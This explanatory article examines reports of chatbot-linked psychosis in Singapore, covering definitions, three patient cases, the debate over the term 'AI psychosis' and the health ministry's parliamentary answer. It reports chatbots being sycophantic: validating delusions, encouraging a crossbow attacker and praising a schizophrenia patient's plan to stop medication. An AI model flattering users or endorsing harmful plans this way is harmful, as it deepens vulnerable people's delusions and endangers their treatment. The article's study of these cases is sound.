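# Reports of AI-linked psychosis in Singapore

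## Psychosis, chatbots and the term "AI psychosis"

In March 2026 the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported that doctors there were seeing patients whose heavy reliance on AI chatbots appeared linked to worsening anxiety, paranoia or a distorted sense of reality. Amelia Sim, a psychosis specialist at Singapore's Institute of Mental Health (IMH), a psychiatric hospital, dated the first such cases to 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Experts warn against overreliance on AI for emotional support* (2026), which retold the CNA story. "AI psychosis" is the informal name for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside intensive chatbot use.

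People can cite a story like this as evidence that such patients exist, that their number is rising, or that chatbots cause their illness. A doctor's description of a patient is strong evidence for the first claim but does not settle the other two. Distinguishing these claims requires some psychiatric vocabulary and a rough idea of how a chatbot works.

### The psychiatric terms

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses contact with reality. Several illnesses can produce it, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and delusional disorder. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, Ragy Girgis, a Columbia University psychiatrist who studies the early stages of psychosis, gives the usual working definition, which requires at least one of four kinds of symptom: delusions, hallucinations, disorganised speech and disorganised behaviour. *Understanding psychosis*, on Singapore's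 public health portal HealthHub, describes hallucinating as seeing or hearing things that others do not, such as a voice in an empty room.

A delusion is a fixed false belief that a person holds despite strong evidence against it. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) quotes the standard American diagnostic manual, which describes delusions as beliefs "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Paranoia is unfounded suspicion that other people mean harm. It ranges from ordinary mistrust to delusions of persecution, so the word "paranoia" in a news report does not by itself establish that anyone was psychotic.

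Most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether a belief is "fixed". Girgis rates conviction on a scale from 0 to 6. Healthy people typically score 1 or 2, a score of 3 to 5 marks a troubling idea that the person can still doubt, and only a 6 is a delusion. Someone who suspects that the moon landings were staged, but can be persuaded that they may not have been, has an odd idea. A man who fears burglars and checks his lock four times, but concedes that he is probably overdoing it, has a strong fear. He has a delusion if he becomes certain that his neighbours enter the flat every night and takes the undamaged lock as proof of their skill.

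Mania is a period of abnormally raised mood and energy with little sleep. The person's thoughts race, they talk faster, their self-esteem rises, and in severe cases they develop delusions, often grandiose ones. Mania matters here because it may well lead a person to spend the whole night typing to a chatbot.

Psychiatrists also distinguish a first episode from a relapse. A student with no psychiatric history is having a first episode if he becomes convinced, over some weeks, that lecturers are sending him coded messages. A woman whose schizophrenia has been stable for years is having a relapse if she stops her tablets and starts hearing voices again. Girgis thinks AI psychosis is more commonly a relapse of this sort, in which something in the chatbot exchange persuades a patient to stop taking medication, though the press writes less about these cases.

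Some young people would have a first psychotic episode during a period of heavy chatbot use even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Girgis puts the risk of schizophrenia at about 1% in the general population and about 9% for the child of an affected parent, with most cases starting between the ages of 15 and 21. Adolescence and early adulthood are also when people use generative AI most, according to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*.

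### How a chatbot comes to agree

A chatbot is a conversational program built on a large language model, which is trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words are likely to follow which. When a user sends a message, the program calculates probabilities for the next fragment of text, selects one, appends it and repeats the process until the reply is complete. This basic loop does not check the reply against the facts. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that the reply can sound coherent, empathic or authoritative without resting on comprehension or verified fact. Engineers call a fluent falsehood of this kind a "hallucination". The term is confusing here because it has nothing to do with a patient's hallucinations, although a confident fabrication can support a patient's delusion.

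In a further stage of training, people compare possible replies and mark the ones they prefer, and developers adjust the model to produce more replies like those. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes chatbots far more pleasant to use. But people tend to like agreement, so training can reward agreement even when the user is wrong. The resulting tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy, and researchers have since measured it in experiments.

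For most users, a chatbot's uncritical agreement does limited harm, such as leaving the flaws in a business plan unnoticed, but it may do more harm to a person developing a delusion. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard describes the process in *Chatbots and delusions* (2025): a user prone to psychosis offers a slightly improbable thought, the chatbot supports it, and over many rounds the thought can move further from reality. Suppose the user writes that a colleague's silence felt pointed, and the chatbot praises the user's instincts. The user's next message may assume the colleague is hostile and ask who else is involved. Girgis similarly describes the harm as a rise in conviction about an idea the person already had, whether from 20% to 30% or from 99% to 100%. He considers the rise to 100% the worst because he believes medicine can manage a fully fixed delusion but cannot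 cure the underlying vulnerability to relapse.

Long conversations strengthen the effect because at each turn the software feeds the earlier conversation, or as much of it as fits, back into the model, which continues that text. After two hundred messages about surveillance, the model is likely to reply about surveillance. Memory features also carry the theme into new chats by storing details from old conversations and inserting them.

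In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues use the old French name for a delusion shared by two people to describe a loop in which the user's messages shape the chatbot's replies, and the replies shape what the user believes and writes next. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*, John Torous, a Harvard Medical School psychiatrist who specialises in treating psychosis, lists the risk factors he sees recurring in public accounts of harm: conversations running to thousands of messages, a belief that the chatbot is sentient and, perhaps, use by voice instead of text. He adds that many people with these risk factors may come to no harm.

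Mania may involve a somewhat different mechanism. Østergaard suspects that chatbot replies feed an elated mood, keep pace with racing thoughts and help keep the person awake. When he posed as a mildly manic user, ChatGPT wrote an enthusiastic pitch for a cryptocurrency tied to the positions of the planets. He acknowledged that this was one conversation and that he may have steered the program towards that answer.

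This account of how harm could arise is plausible, but it does not establish how often the loop produces illness or which way it runs in a given patient. Olisaeloka and colleagues, who describe the loop in some detail, accept that it can also start with unrecognised symptoms that drive a person to the chatbot.

### From a 2023 editorial to a common phrase

In August 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* on whether chatbots might bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis. He saw a danger in how odd the experience is, because the exchange feels like correspondence with a real person even though the user knows it is not, and the program's obscure workings leave plenty of room for suspicion. He had no verified cases to support this concern when he wrote. Dolan (2025) recalls in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that the editorial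 sounded speculative at the time, and Østergaard has since described it in much the same way.

Over the next two years chatbot users, and more often their relatives, wrote to him with accounts that seemed to fit. In 2025 newspapers and magazines ran a series of such stories, a few of which ended in deaths. By late July he had completed a second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*, subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". He said in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that he was personally quite certain of a causal link, but that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" until somebody tested it. He asked for case reports by clinicians who had examined the patients, interviews with patients, and experiments on volunteers.

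The term "AI psychosis" spread faster than research on it. In September 2025 a contributor to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, where people record new English words, logged the phrase in Garson's *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*. It had reached Singapore by the same month. *AI Psychosis* (Chong, 2025), a psychiatrist's column in The Straits Times, opens with a patient who thought he might be "the first case of ChatGPT-induced psychosis in Singapore". Once a label is in use, patients mention chatbots more readily and doctors ask about them more often, which can make cases seem more numerous even if they are not.

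AI psychosis is not a recognised diagnosis. Hudon (2026), in *Reports of ‘AI psychosis’ in patients are emerging*, calls the term a shorthand among clinicians and researchers. Annabelle Psychology, the Singapore practice of clinical psychologist Annabelle Chow, whom CNA also interviewed, also says it is not an official diagnosis. A doctor who treats such a patient will normally record an established disorder, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder with psychotic features, and mention the chatbot only in the notes, if at all.

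### Sorting cases by the role of the AI

Press accounts use the term "AI psychosis" for very different events. Software engineer Matthew Flathers, Torous, and Spencer Roux, who has lived experience of schizophrenia, tried to separate these events in *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis* (2026), a paper from the Division of Digital Psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They sort cases by the AI system's role: catalyst, amplifier, coauthor or object.

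A chatbot acts as a catalyst when it sets off psychotic symptoms in someone who was previously healthy. The best example is a father whose question about pi grew into more than 300 hours of exchanges and a belief in mathematical formulas that could alter reality. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that he had no previous psychiatric diagnosis, but he also developed insomnia, which can itself push a vulnerable person towards psychosis. Researchers call such a factor a confounder because it could explain the illness or its link with chatbot use.

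A chatbot acts as an amplifier when it strengthens symptoms that are already present. For example, an Australian woman was in the early stages of psychosis when a chatbot validated her distorted beliefs, and she got worse.

In the coauthor role, the chatbot and user develop a harmful story together, and the user sometimes acts on it. In 2021 a young man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. Torous says court records showed that the man's AI companion had affirmed his description of himself as an assassin and encouraged him as the idea became a plan.

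In the object role, the delusion is about the AI. A man in Florida believed he had contacted a sentient being called Juliet through ChatGPT. He later thought OpenAI had cut off his access to her, and his grief led to a fatal encounter with police.

Asking what would happen without the chatbot helps distinguish the roles. Torous imagines a person who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe a chatbot has supernatural powers. Without the chatbot, the schizophrenia would probably develop anyway, with delusions about something else. He contrasts this with a patient whose illness is under control until a make-believe romance with a chatbot keeps her up at night and away from her friends. Removing the chatbot might well help her. Only in the catalyst role would the person have stayed well without the chatbot. Torous believes such cases are very rare and the other three roles are more common,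 though this is a clinician's impression rather than a count.

The boundaries between the categories are unclear. The Florida man already had a severe mental illness, according to Aarhus University, so the AI could have been an amplifier as well as the object. The definition of an amplifier also varies. The paper's definition refers to pre-existing psychiatric symptoms, while Torous in his interview describes patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. A person with early symptoms that no doctor has yet noticed is an amplifier case under the first definition but could pass for a catalyst case under the second. Such cases are not unusual, because psychosis often builds up gradually before anyone seeks help, and a newspaper reader or a hurried emergency doctor cannot see that undocumented history.

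### The dispute over the name

Many researchers dislike the term, for different reasons. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco, objects that it implies that chatbots directly cause psychosis. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* he describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers when manic. The showers are an early sign of the episode rather than its cause, and heavy chatbot use could be a similar sign. Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis".

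James MacCabe, a psychosis researcher at King's College London, objects to the term for a different reason. In a WIRED passage that Garson quotes, he says that chatbots seem to affect only delusions and no other features of psychosis, and he proposes "AI delusional disorder" instead. Under Girgis's definition, a delusion alone counts as a psychotic symptom, so part of this disagreement is about how narrowly to use the word "psychosis". MacCabe's term also has problems, because delusional disorder typically involves beliefs that could be true and leaves daily life fairly intact, whereas Tong and colleagues find that the reported cases often feature bizarre beliefs and drastic changes in behaviour.

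A more serious objection is that the label covers people who are not psychotic by any definition. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that in some reported cases, chatbot replies reinforced strongly held ideas that fall short of psychosis. Girgis notes that people even apply the label to suicides linked to chatbots, although suicidal thoughts are not a psychotic symptom. Torous complains that any case involving AI now gets the label, which obscures the few cases that a chatbot may really have triggered.

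Some also argue that these cases don't need a new name. Patients have long believed that the radio or the television was speaking to them, and *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary, treats the chatbot cases as a modern form of a familiar illness. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, sees an important change. He says in Pharmaceutical Technology's *AI psychosis* that people used to have delusions about technology and now have them with it. Torous says he can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, but a chatbot does answer.

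Those who keep the term mostly do so because clinicians see a pattern and need a name for it before research has settled what it is. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, use "AI psychosis" strictly as a descriptive label and propose no new syndrome. Olisaeloka and colleagues keep it as a provisional label. They want doctors to routinely ask patients with new psychotic symptoms about chatbot use, which is easier to teach if the pattern has a name. Tong and colleagues go further and choose "AI-induced psychosis", while insisting that "induced" does not imply causation. That is hard to sustain, because in psychiatry's existing diagnosis of substance-induced psychosis, the word means that the drug produced the symptoms.

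Sarma's "AI-associated psychosis" seems the safest of the alternatives, since it describes what a doctor can observe and leaves the cause open. But it fits only patients who were psychotic, and CNA's description, which includes anxiety, paranoia and distorted perception, also covers people who were not. Torous would rather ask whether AI was the catalyst for each patient than whether the case is "AI psychosis". Answering that requires a history of the patient's symptoms, sleep, drug use and earlier illness, starting before they used the chatbot.

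## Three patients described by psychiatrists in Singapore

Only fragments of such a history are public for the patients in Singapore. The press has described three of them individually. CNA's story of March 2026 describes an anxious man who came to believe that the outside world was unsafe. Chong's *AI Psychosis*, the Straits Times column of September 2025, describes a consultant who came to believe he was a god after several nights without sleep, and a man with schizophrenia who asked ChatGPT whether he could stop his medication. The Straits Times' *Chong Siow Ann* page lists Chong as vice-chairman (research) of the medical board at IMH and a senior consultant psychiatrist there.

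### What the doctors told CNA

Free Malaysia Today, whose version of the CNA story appeared on 16 March 2026, quotes two clinicians from Singapore, Amelia Sim and Annabelle Chow. Only Sim spoke about her own patients. She was treating several people whose mental health had deteriorated after frequent exchanges with chatbots. The story gives no exact number and describes one of the patients. "Deteriorated" could describe worsening anxiety as well as psychosis.

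Chow said a chatbot's conversational style can create an "echo chamber" because "they tend to agree with whatever you are saying", a tendency known as sycophancy. Her remarks help to explain how a chatbot could do harm, but they add no cases to Sim's. She may have seen similar patients, though the story describes none. In September 2025, her practice, Annabelle Psychology, published an article with four examples, all from overseas, three of which concern suicide or suicidal thoughts.

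Free Malaysia Today also included comments from two Malaysian specialists, who warned generally that digital tools cannot replace professional care. Neither was talking about patients in Singapore, so the article's claim that doctors there were seeing these patients rests on one psychiatrist with several patients.

Chong's column supports Sim's account, though perhaps not independently. He wrote that a few of his fellow psychiatrists had also seen psychosis in which some engagement with AI was the cause or the trigger. Sim works at the same hospital and dates her first cases to the same year, so she may be one of the colleagues he meant. The "few anecdotal cases" in the Singapore Ministry of Health's *Recorded Incidences of AI-Induced Psychosis in Past Three Years* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, could also include some of these patients. The column, the CNA story and the ministry's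 answer may therefore describe much the same handful of people rather than three separate sets of cases.

Sim specialises in psychosis, so by 2025 she would have met patients who used chatbots heavily even if the chatbots did them no harm. Her report suggests more than coincidence because she judged that these patients got worse after they began using chatbots heavily. Her judgement deserves weight because she examined them. But she met them after they had begun to deteriorate, and she had to reconstruct the order of events from what patients and families remembered.

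### The man who kept asking for reassurance

Sim's patient already struggled with anxiety. He saw threats around him and repeatedly asked a chatbot for reassurance about them. "It kept giving information because he kept asking about it," Sim said. The replies reinforced his fears, and he eventually believed that the outside world was unsafe.

Sim does not say what his fears were, so this example of the steps is invented. Suppose a man worries that a stranger may attack him on the train, and he asks a chatbot whether the trains are safe. The chatbot says the risk is very low, mentions a few incidents and suggests staying alert to people who behave oddly. He feels better that evening. The next morning he is alert, as advised, and notices a passenger staring at him. He asks the chatbot what staring can mean, and it lists several possibilities, including hostility. He now suspects the passenger,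 so he asks how to tell whether someone is following him.

Each of those replies could be accurate, and sensible for a person who asked once, but the repetition causes trouble. Therapists who treat anxiety regard constant reassurance-seeking as a habit that keeps the anxiety going, because each answer brings relief, which encourages the person to ask again when the doubt soon returns. In the example, each answer also gives the man a new danger to worry about. If he stops taking the train, he misses the uneventful journeys that might have calmed him.

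People sought reassurance in this way long before chatbots existed. In *Dr Chatbot is patient and kind. Should doctors fear this rival?*, Chong (2026) describes a man who arrived with a thick folder of test results after years of visits to specialists, still looking for an answer. The specialists had eventually stopped looking and insisted that he see a psychiatrist. Friends and relatives also run out of patience, or point out that they have already answered the question. A chatbot will usually keep answering at any hour, however many times the question is rephrased.

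This differs from Chow's echo chamber, in which the chatbot agrees with the user. In Sim's description, the chatbot supplied information, which it could have done while disagreeing with her patient about how serious the threat was. Sim also told CNA that there is a powerful allure in "having something that says what you want to hear", but this doesn't fit her patient well, since he presumably wanted to hear that he was safe. If her description is right, a less sycophantic chatbot might not have helped him much, and he would have needed one that could detect the pattern in his questions and stop answering them.

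The chatbot seems to have amplified the man's anxiety rather than caused it, because he was anxious before he turned to it. It is less clear whether he became psychotic. His belief that the outside world was unsafe could be a delusion of persecution or a product of severe anxiety, depending on how firmly he held it, which Sim does not say. He was under the care of a psychosis specialist, which suggests psychosis but does not establish it, since such specialists also assess people with early or doubtful symptoms.

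The main confounder is the man's anxiety. Anxiety disorders can worsen without chatbot use. Anxiety and growing suspicion are also common in the months before a first psychotic episode, so the man may have been asking about threats because he was already becoming ill. In that case, the chatbot may have sped up his illness or made no difference.

The published account leaves out most of what a doctor would need to choose between these possibilities. It gives no age, diagnosis or treatment, and no information on sleep, drug use or earlier episodes. It does not name the chatbot or give the number of hours he spent on it. It also includes none of the chatbot's replies, although the explanation depends on what they contained. His outcome is not reported either. If he had improved soon after he stopped asking the chatbot, with no other change in his treatment, the case against the chatbot would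 be stronger.

### The consultant who stopped sleeping

Chong gives more detail about the man who said, with a hint of pride, that he might be Singapore's first case of ChatGPT-induced psychosis. He was in his thirties, worked entirely from home as an analytics consultant, and had previously been physically and mentally healthy. He spent several nights without sleep in long exchanges with ChatGPT. In the days before he entered hospital, he became convinced that he and everything else in the world were "illusory", created by a superintelligent AI system, and that he was a "god incarnate". His bizarre and uncharacteristically aggressive behaviour alarmed his parents, and police eventually escorted him to the hospital.

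This man was almost certainly psychotic. His beliefs were plainly false, he held them firmly enough to act on them, and a psychiatrist with long experience of psychosis examined him. If Chong is right about his previous health, this was his first episode.

The chatbot seems to have been a catalyst, since the illness followed a bout of intense use in a man with no known earlier symptoms. AI was also the object of the delusion, because he thought an AI system had made the world. However, the delusion's content is weak evidence of what caused the illness. He had spent several nights talking to ChatGPT at a time when newspapers were writing a lot about superintelligence, and he could have drawn the idea from either.

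Sleep loss is the obvious confounder, and it can be a trigger of mania as well as a symptom. The grandiose beliefs and sudden aggression would fit a manic episode too, though Chong does not give a diagnosis. At least three sequences are compatible with what he reports:

- The conversations were so absorbing that the man stayed up for them, and the lack of sleep tipped him into psychosis. The chatbot then mattered mostly as a reason to stay awake, and an absorbing video game might have done the same.
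- He was already becoming manic. He no longer felt the need to sleep, and he filled the nights with ChatGPT because nobody else was awake.
- The chatbot's replies developed his ideas about an illusory world night after night, and the conversations harmed him through their content, with sleep loss making things worse.

A careful history could do much to distinguish these sequences. A person who stays up for a conversation is usually exhausted the next day, whereas a person in a manic episode may sleep two hours and feel very well. The chat log would also help, because it records what the man wrote before the first sleepless night. If he was already writing rapidly about his special powers, the illness came first. If he began with ordinary questions about work and the idea of an illusory world first appeared in one of ChatGPT's replies, the third sequence would look much more likely. Chong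 reproduces nothing from the conversations, so a reader cannot tell what ChatGPT contributed to the beliefs.

Other clinicians have published similar cases with fuller patient histories. In *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, Østergaard (2026) reports that a Danish student with no family history of mental illness, no drug use and no sign of physical disease became manic over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. *You're Not Crazy* describes a medical professional who first turned to the chatbot after a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call. In Chong's account, the sleepless nights and the long exchanges coincide, so it is less clear which came first.

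Chong also leaves out family history, drug and alcohol use, and the results of any medical tests. HealthHub lists physical examinations and blood tests as possible parts of an assessment for psychosis, because other medical conditions can produce the same symptoms. The consultant may well have had both. Chong was writing an opinion column for the general public and had to protect the patient's privacy, so the omissions don't suggest carelessness, but they limit how far others can check his reading of the case.

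The consultant was older than the ages at which, according to Girgis, most schizophrenia begins, which makes it a little less likely that his illness began during a week of heavy chatbot use by coincidence. But many people have a first psychotic episode in their thirties, and bipolar disorder can also appear then. Chong advised him to stay on his medication, as he advised the man with schizophrenia. Chong evidently thought the consultant could become ill again and that keeping him away from ChatGPT would not be enough to prevent it.

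The patient's own diagnosis is weak evidence of what happened to him. He knew he had been ill, which suggests he had recovered some insight. But the phrase "ChatGPT-induced psychosis" was already in the news, and it was a more interesting explanation than a breakdown after a week of poor sleep.

### The man who asked about his medication

Chong's other patient already had schizophrenia. He felt well and asked ChatGPT whether he could stop taking his medication. According to Chong, the chatbot answered with fawning praise for his "journey of courageously pursuing (his) own course". He relapsed soon afterwards and went into hospital.

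This is the least unusual of the three cases, and the chatbot's role is the easiest to follow. The patient asked a medical question, received a flattering and dangerous answer, and became ill as psychiatrists would expect of someone who stops taking antipsychotic medication. Explaining the relapse requires no theory of how software might alter a person's sense of reality. Girgis believes this kind of relapse is more common than the dramatic cases.

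Even in this case, ChatGPT's role in the relapse is uncertain. Chong strongly implies that the man stopped his medication but does not say so, and gives no dates for the conversation, the last dose or the first returning symptom. The man had also thought of stopping before ChatGPT replied. Many people with schizophrenia stop their medication, often because they feel well or dislike the side effects, and he might have done so even if ChatGPT had discouraged him or not answered at all.

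The relapse may also have begun before the man asked ChatGPT his question. People who are becoming psychotic often stop recognising that they are ill and see less reason for treatment, so the question might have been an early sign of the relapse. Missed doses before the conversation, stress, poor sleep or drug use could also have contributed, but Chong does not say whether any of these were present. If the chatbot persuaded the man to stop his medication, however, stopping was how the chatbot harmed him, rather than a separate explanation for the relapse.

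The four roles do not fit this patient very well. His case meets Torous's description of an amplifier, which depends on a documented history of psychosis. But he said he felt well when he asked, so there may have been no active symptoms to amplify. Nothing in Chong's description suggests that he discussed a delusion with ChatGPT, or that the chatbot agreed with one. His case is closer to a relapse set off by bad medical advice, which a misguided friend or a website hostile to psychiatry could also have given him.

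The man had a relationship with the chatbot that a website could not so easily have offered. He felt that it understood him better than anyone else did, and he found it more validating than his sessions with Chong or his family's support. Chong writes that this disturbed him more than anything else about the case. It also matters to the causal question, because people are more likely to act on advice from a source they trust. A psychiatrist who wants a patient to continue treatment has to bring up relapse and side effects, which patients don't always welcome, so a chatbot that simply approves of the patient's plan will often be more pleasant to talk to.

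This is the only one of the three accounts that includes any of the chatbot's words, and it includes very few. The full reply may have included a warning to consult a doctor first, as chatbot replies on medical subjects often do. The man's phrasing may also have mattered, since "Can I stop my tablets?" and "I have decided to follow my own path and stop my tablets" are likely to get different answers. Companies change their chatbots often, so without a date and a version nobody can say whether ChatGPT would still have given that answer by the time the column appeared.

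### Cause, trigger or amplifier

Charmaine Tan, who heads both the Early Psychosis Intervention Programme and the Department of Psychosis at IMH, told Chong that highly immersive or adversarial exchanges with AI might trigger or worsen psychotic symptoms in people who were already vulnerable. She expected to see more such cases as AI spread. She did not think AI directly causes psychosis, and called it "an amplifier in those who are predisposed".

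Tan uses "amplifier" more broadly than Flathers, Torous and Roux, whose classification applies the term to symptoms that already exist. Her use also covers predisposed people, who may have no symptoms. The consultant would be a catalyst case in their classification, but he could be an amplifier case for Tan if he had some hidden vulnerability.

Chong seems to take two positions in the same column. He introduces the consultant as an example of something new in his career, psychosis "precipitated not by biology or substances" but by AI. Later, discussing media reports of people who became ill with no previous diagnosis, he says clinicians like him would suspect hidden or latent risk factors. These positions can be reconciled, because psychiatrists commonly separate what makes a person vulnerable to an illness, such as an inherited risk, from what precipitates a particular episode, such as a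 bereavement or a drug. A chatbot could precipitate psychosis in someone who was genetically vulnerable to it. But "not by biology" is still too strong, because the consultant had gone several nights without sleep.

So "AI caused it" and "AI amplified it" can both be true of the same patient. Suppose the consultant had a vulnerability that would never have made him ill if he hadn't opened ChatGPT. Tan could say that AI had amplified a predisposition, the consultant's parents could say that ChatGPT had made their son ill, and both would be right. They could still disagree about Torous's question of what would have happened without the chatbot, and a single patient's history is seldom enough to answer it.

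Predisposition is also a weak explanation if doctors assume a latent risk in every patient who becomes psychotic after using a chatbot, because then no case can count as evidence that a chatbot harmed someone who was not predisposed. The claim needs evidence from outside the episode, such as relatives with psychosis or bipolar disorder, odd beliefs or a decline at work before the heavy use began, or another episode years later with no chatbot involved. The man with schizophrenia was clearly vulnerable. Sim's patient had anxiety, which is a much weaker sign of vulnerability to psychosis. Chong gives no evidence that the consultant was vulnerable.

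Tan, an experienced clinician, expects more cases and presents this as her "sense". Her forecast would come true in one respect even if chatbots were harmless, because a growing share of all patients will have used one before they fell ill.

### What Chong advised

Psychosis has the awkward feature that the patient often does not know that he is ill and may resist help, so Chong put his effort into preventing a relapse. He advised both of his patients to stay on their medication and to limit their time online. He asked their families to watch for early warning signs:

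- increasing withdrawal from other people;
- secretive chatbot sessions that last all night;
- a defensive attachment to the chatbot;
- a belief that the chatbot is somehow special.

Much of this advice is useful whether chatbot use causes the illness or results from it. A family that notices all-night chatbot sessions can interrupt the process if the sessions bring on psychosis, and will know that the patient needs a doctor if they are an early symptom of mania. Medication also protects a patient with schizophrenia against relapse from causes unrelated to chatbots.

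The case for limiting time online depends more on Chong's view of the cause. He thinks time matters most, and that hours a day of absorbed conversation raise the risk of psychosis. The consultant's case fits that view, but the case of the man with schizophrenia fits it less well. The exchange Chong blames for his relapse could have taken a minute, so he could have asked the same question and received the same answer under a daily limit. A more useful rule for him would be to take any question about medication to his doctor, and perhaps to tell his family when he was thinking of stopping it.

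Chong's signs might also miss someone like Sim's patient. An anxious man may not think the chatbot is special or become defensive about it, and his family may see his withdrawal as caution. Annabelle Psychology's longer list of warning signs includes feeling unable to cope without the chatbot, which would probably have flagged him earlier. The practice also recommends limiting use late at night and during stressful periods, which suits the consultant's problem better than a general cap on hours.

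Chong did not think families could take full responsibility, and he assigned more of it to the companies that build and sell chatbots. He wants them to make clear in every exchange that the user is talking to a program with no thoughts or feelings. The cases of his own two patients do not strongly support this measure. The consultant apparently knew that he was talking to an AI, and his delusion centred on a superintelligent AI. The man with schizophrenia valued the chatbot's understanding above that of people, and it is unclear whether a reminder would have changed his mind.

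Some of the other proposals that Chong relays from commentators address what went wrong more directly. One is to monitor conversations for signs of distress and respond with a crisis message or an enforced break. A break on the consultant's second sleepless night might have led him to go to bed, though he could have switched to another chatbot. Another proposal is a "digital advance directive", which lets a person set limits on a chatbot while he is well that stay in force if he becomes ill. The man with schizophrenia could have used one to block advice on stopping his medication, but the consultant would have had no reason to set one up because, by Chong's account, he had never been mentally ill.

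## The health ministry's answer and whether cases were rising

In his September 2025 column, Chong wondered whether patients like his might be early cases in an epidemic. Nearly six months later, an opposition politician asked the government for figures on such cases.

### The exchange of 4 March 2026

He Ting Ru, a Workers' Party member of Parliament for Sengkang, asked the health minister, Ong Ye Kung, for a written answer on whether the ministry was aware of a rise in recorded cases of "AI-induced psychosis". If so, she wanted the number of cases in each of the past three years. She also asked how the ministry was working with partners to study and tackle the problem.

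In its reply, the Singapore Ministry of Health acknowledged international reports of psychological disturbances potentially related to intensive AI use, but said that "this is not an established clinical diagnosis". It said it had seen "a few anecdotal cases" but "no clear trends" of a rise in Singapore. It was monitoring the matter closely because it regarded the potential health risk from AI and digital media as a real concern.

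The ministry gave no yearly figures. He Ting Ru had asked for them only if cases were increasing, so a minister who saw no increase did not strictly have to supply them. On the third part of her question, the ministry named no partner or study and did not explain how it was monitoring cases.

Ministers gave figures in answer to other questions that day. The Workers' Party's *Written Answers to WP's Oral Questions and Written Questions* (2026) includes an average of 35 fires a year in blue recycling bins and about 4,000 pieces of feedback a year about pets in public housing. About 20% of the pet feedback in 2025 concerned people who kept too many animals, but the minister could give no earlier figure because the housing board had not tracked that category before 2025. Cases of chatbot-linked psychosis are probably untracked too, because doctors have no diagnosis to record and the ministry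 therefore has no obvious category to count.

"No clear trends" could therefore mean that the ministry had counted cases and found them steady, that it had seen a rise too small to be sure of, or that it had no systematic data. The last seems most likely, because the ministry called the few cases it knew of "anecdotal". That word suggests that it heard about them from somebody, rather than through a system that would also have picked up others, and does not cast doubt on whether the patients were ill.

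The health ministry gave its answer twelve days before Free Malaysia Today published its version of the story told by doctors who spoke to CNA, so the answer was not a rebuttal of those doctors.

### Later official statements

The government does not appear to have published a case count since then. At the end of August 2026 it was closely watching chatbots as another online space where children and teenagers need protection, according to Berita Harian's *S'pura sedia ambil langkah berwaspada kawal 'AI chatbot' demi keselamatan kanak-kanak* (2026). The two patients Chong described, however, were adults.

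In November, Tan Kiat How told Parliament that people who contact national mindline 1771, the country's mental health helpline, most often raise emotional needs, mental health challenges such as anxiety and workplace burnout, and relationship problems (CNA, *Tan Kiat How on most common problems heard on national mindline 1771*, 2026). Chatbot-linked psychosis is not on the list, but its absence is weak evidence of how common it is. A rare illness would not reach the top three even if cases had doubled in a year, and people who are sure that a chatbot has revealed the truth to them have little reason to call a helpline.

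HealthHub now has a passage on "AI psychosis" with a list of warning signs. It calls the condition an emerging concern that needs more research, and gives no figures.

### Several patients on one doctor's list

Sim was treating several of these patients, while the ministry saw no clear trend. Both can be true, because one doctor's patients are a small and unusual sample of the country's patients.

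If 40 people in Singapore had chatbot-linked psychotic symptoms each year and the country had 200 psychiatrists, the average psychiatrist would see one such patient every five years. But patients with psychosis go disproportionately to psychosis specialists, so one specialist might see six in a year while most of her colleagues see none. If a colleague's clinic closed and its referrals came to her, she might see ten the next year even though the national total was still 40.

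Chance also matters a good deal with numbers this small. If a doctor sees nine such patients over two years, and each was equally likely to turn up in either year, seven or more will fall in the second year about 9% of the time. With many doctors in the country, a few will see a jump like that even when nothing has changed, and those doctors have the most reason to talk to a journalist.

In one sense the number of cases must have risen, because hardly anybody could have had a psychotic episode involving a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The three years that He Ting Ru asked about begin almost at that point, so a full count would very probably have shown an increase from close to zero. She could not have learned from that count whether more people in Singapore were becoming psychotic, or whether the number was about the same and some of their episodes now involved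 a chatbot.

### What can push the count up

Recorded cases can rise because doctors ask about chatbots more often, even if the real number of cases stays the same. In a hypothetical example, doctors see 1,000 patients with psychosis each year, 40 of whom have chatbot-linked symptoms. The doctors ask 10% of the patients about chatbots in the first year and 50% in the second. If they choose whom to ask at random and every patient answers accurately, they would record about 4 cases in the first year and 20 in the second.

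An analyst who knew what share of patients the doctors had asked could correct for this, but only if the doctors asked everybody or at least chose whom to ask in the same way each year. The correction divides the number of cases found by the share of patients asked, so 4 cases at 10% and 20 cases at 50% both give 40. But doctors do not choose at random. They are more likely to ask a young man who talks about superintelligence than an elderly woman who hears her late husband's voice. Suppose that in the first year they ask the 10% of patients who seem likeliest to have used a chatbot heavily, 100 people, and find 20 of the 40 cases. In the second year they ask 50%, or 500 people, and find 36 of the 40. The correction then gives 200 cases in the first year and 72 in the second, a steep fall, although the true number was 40 in both years.

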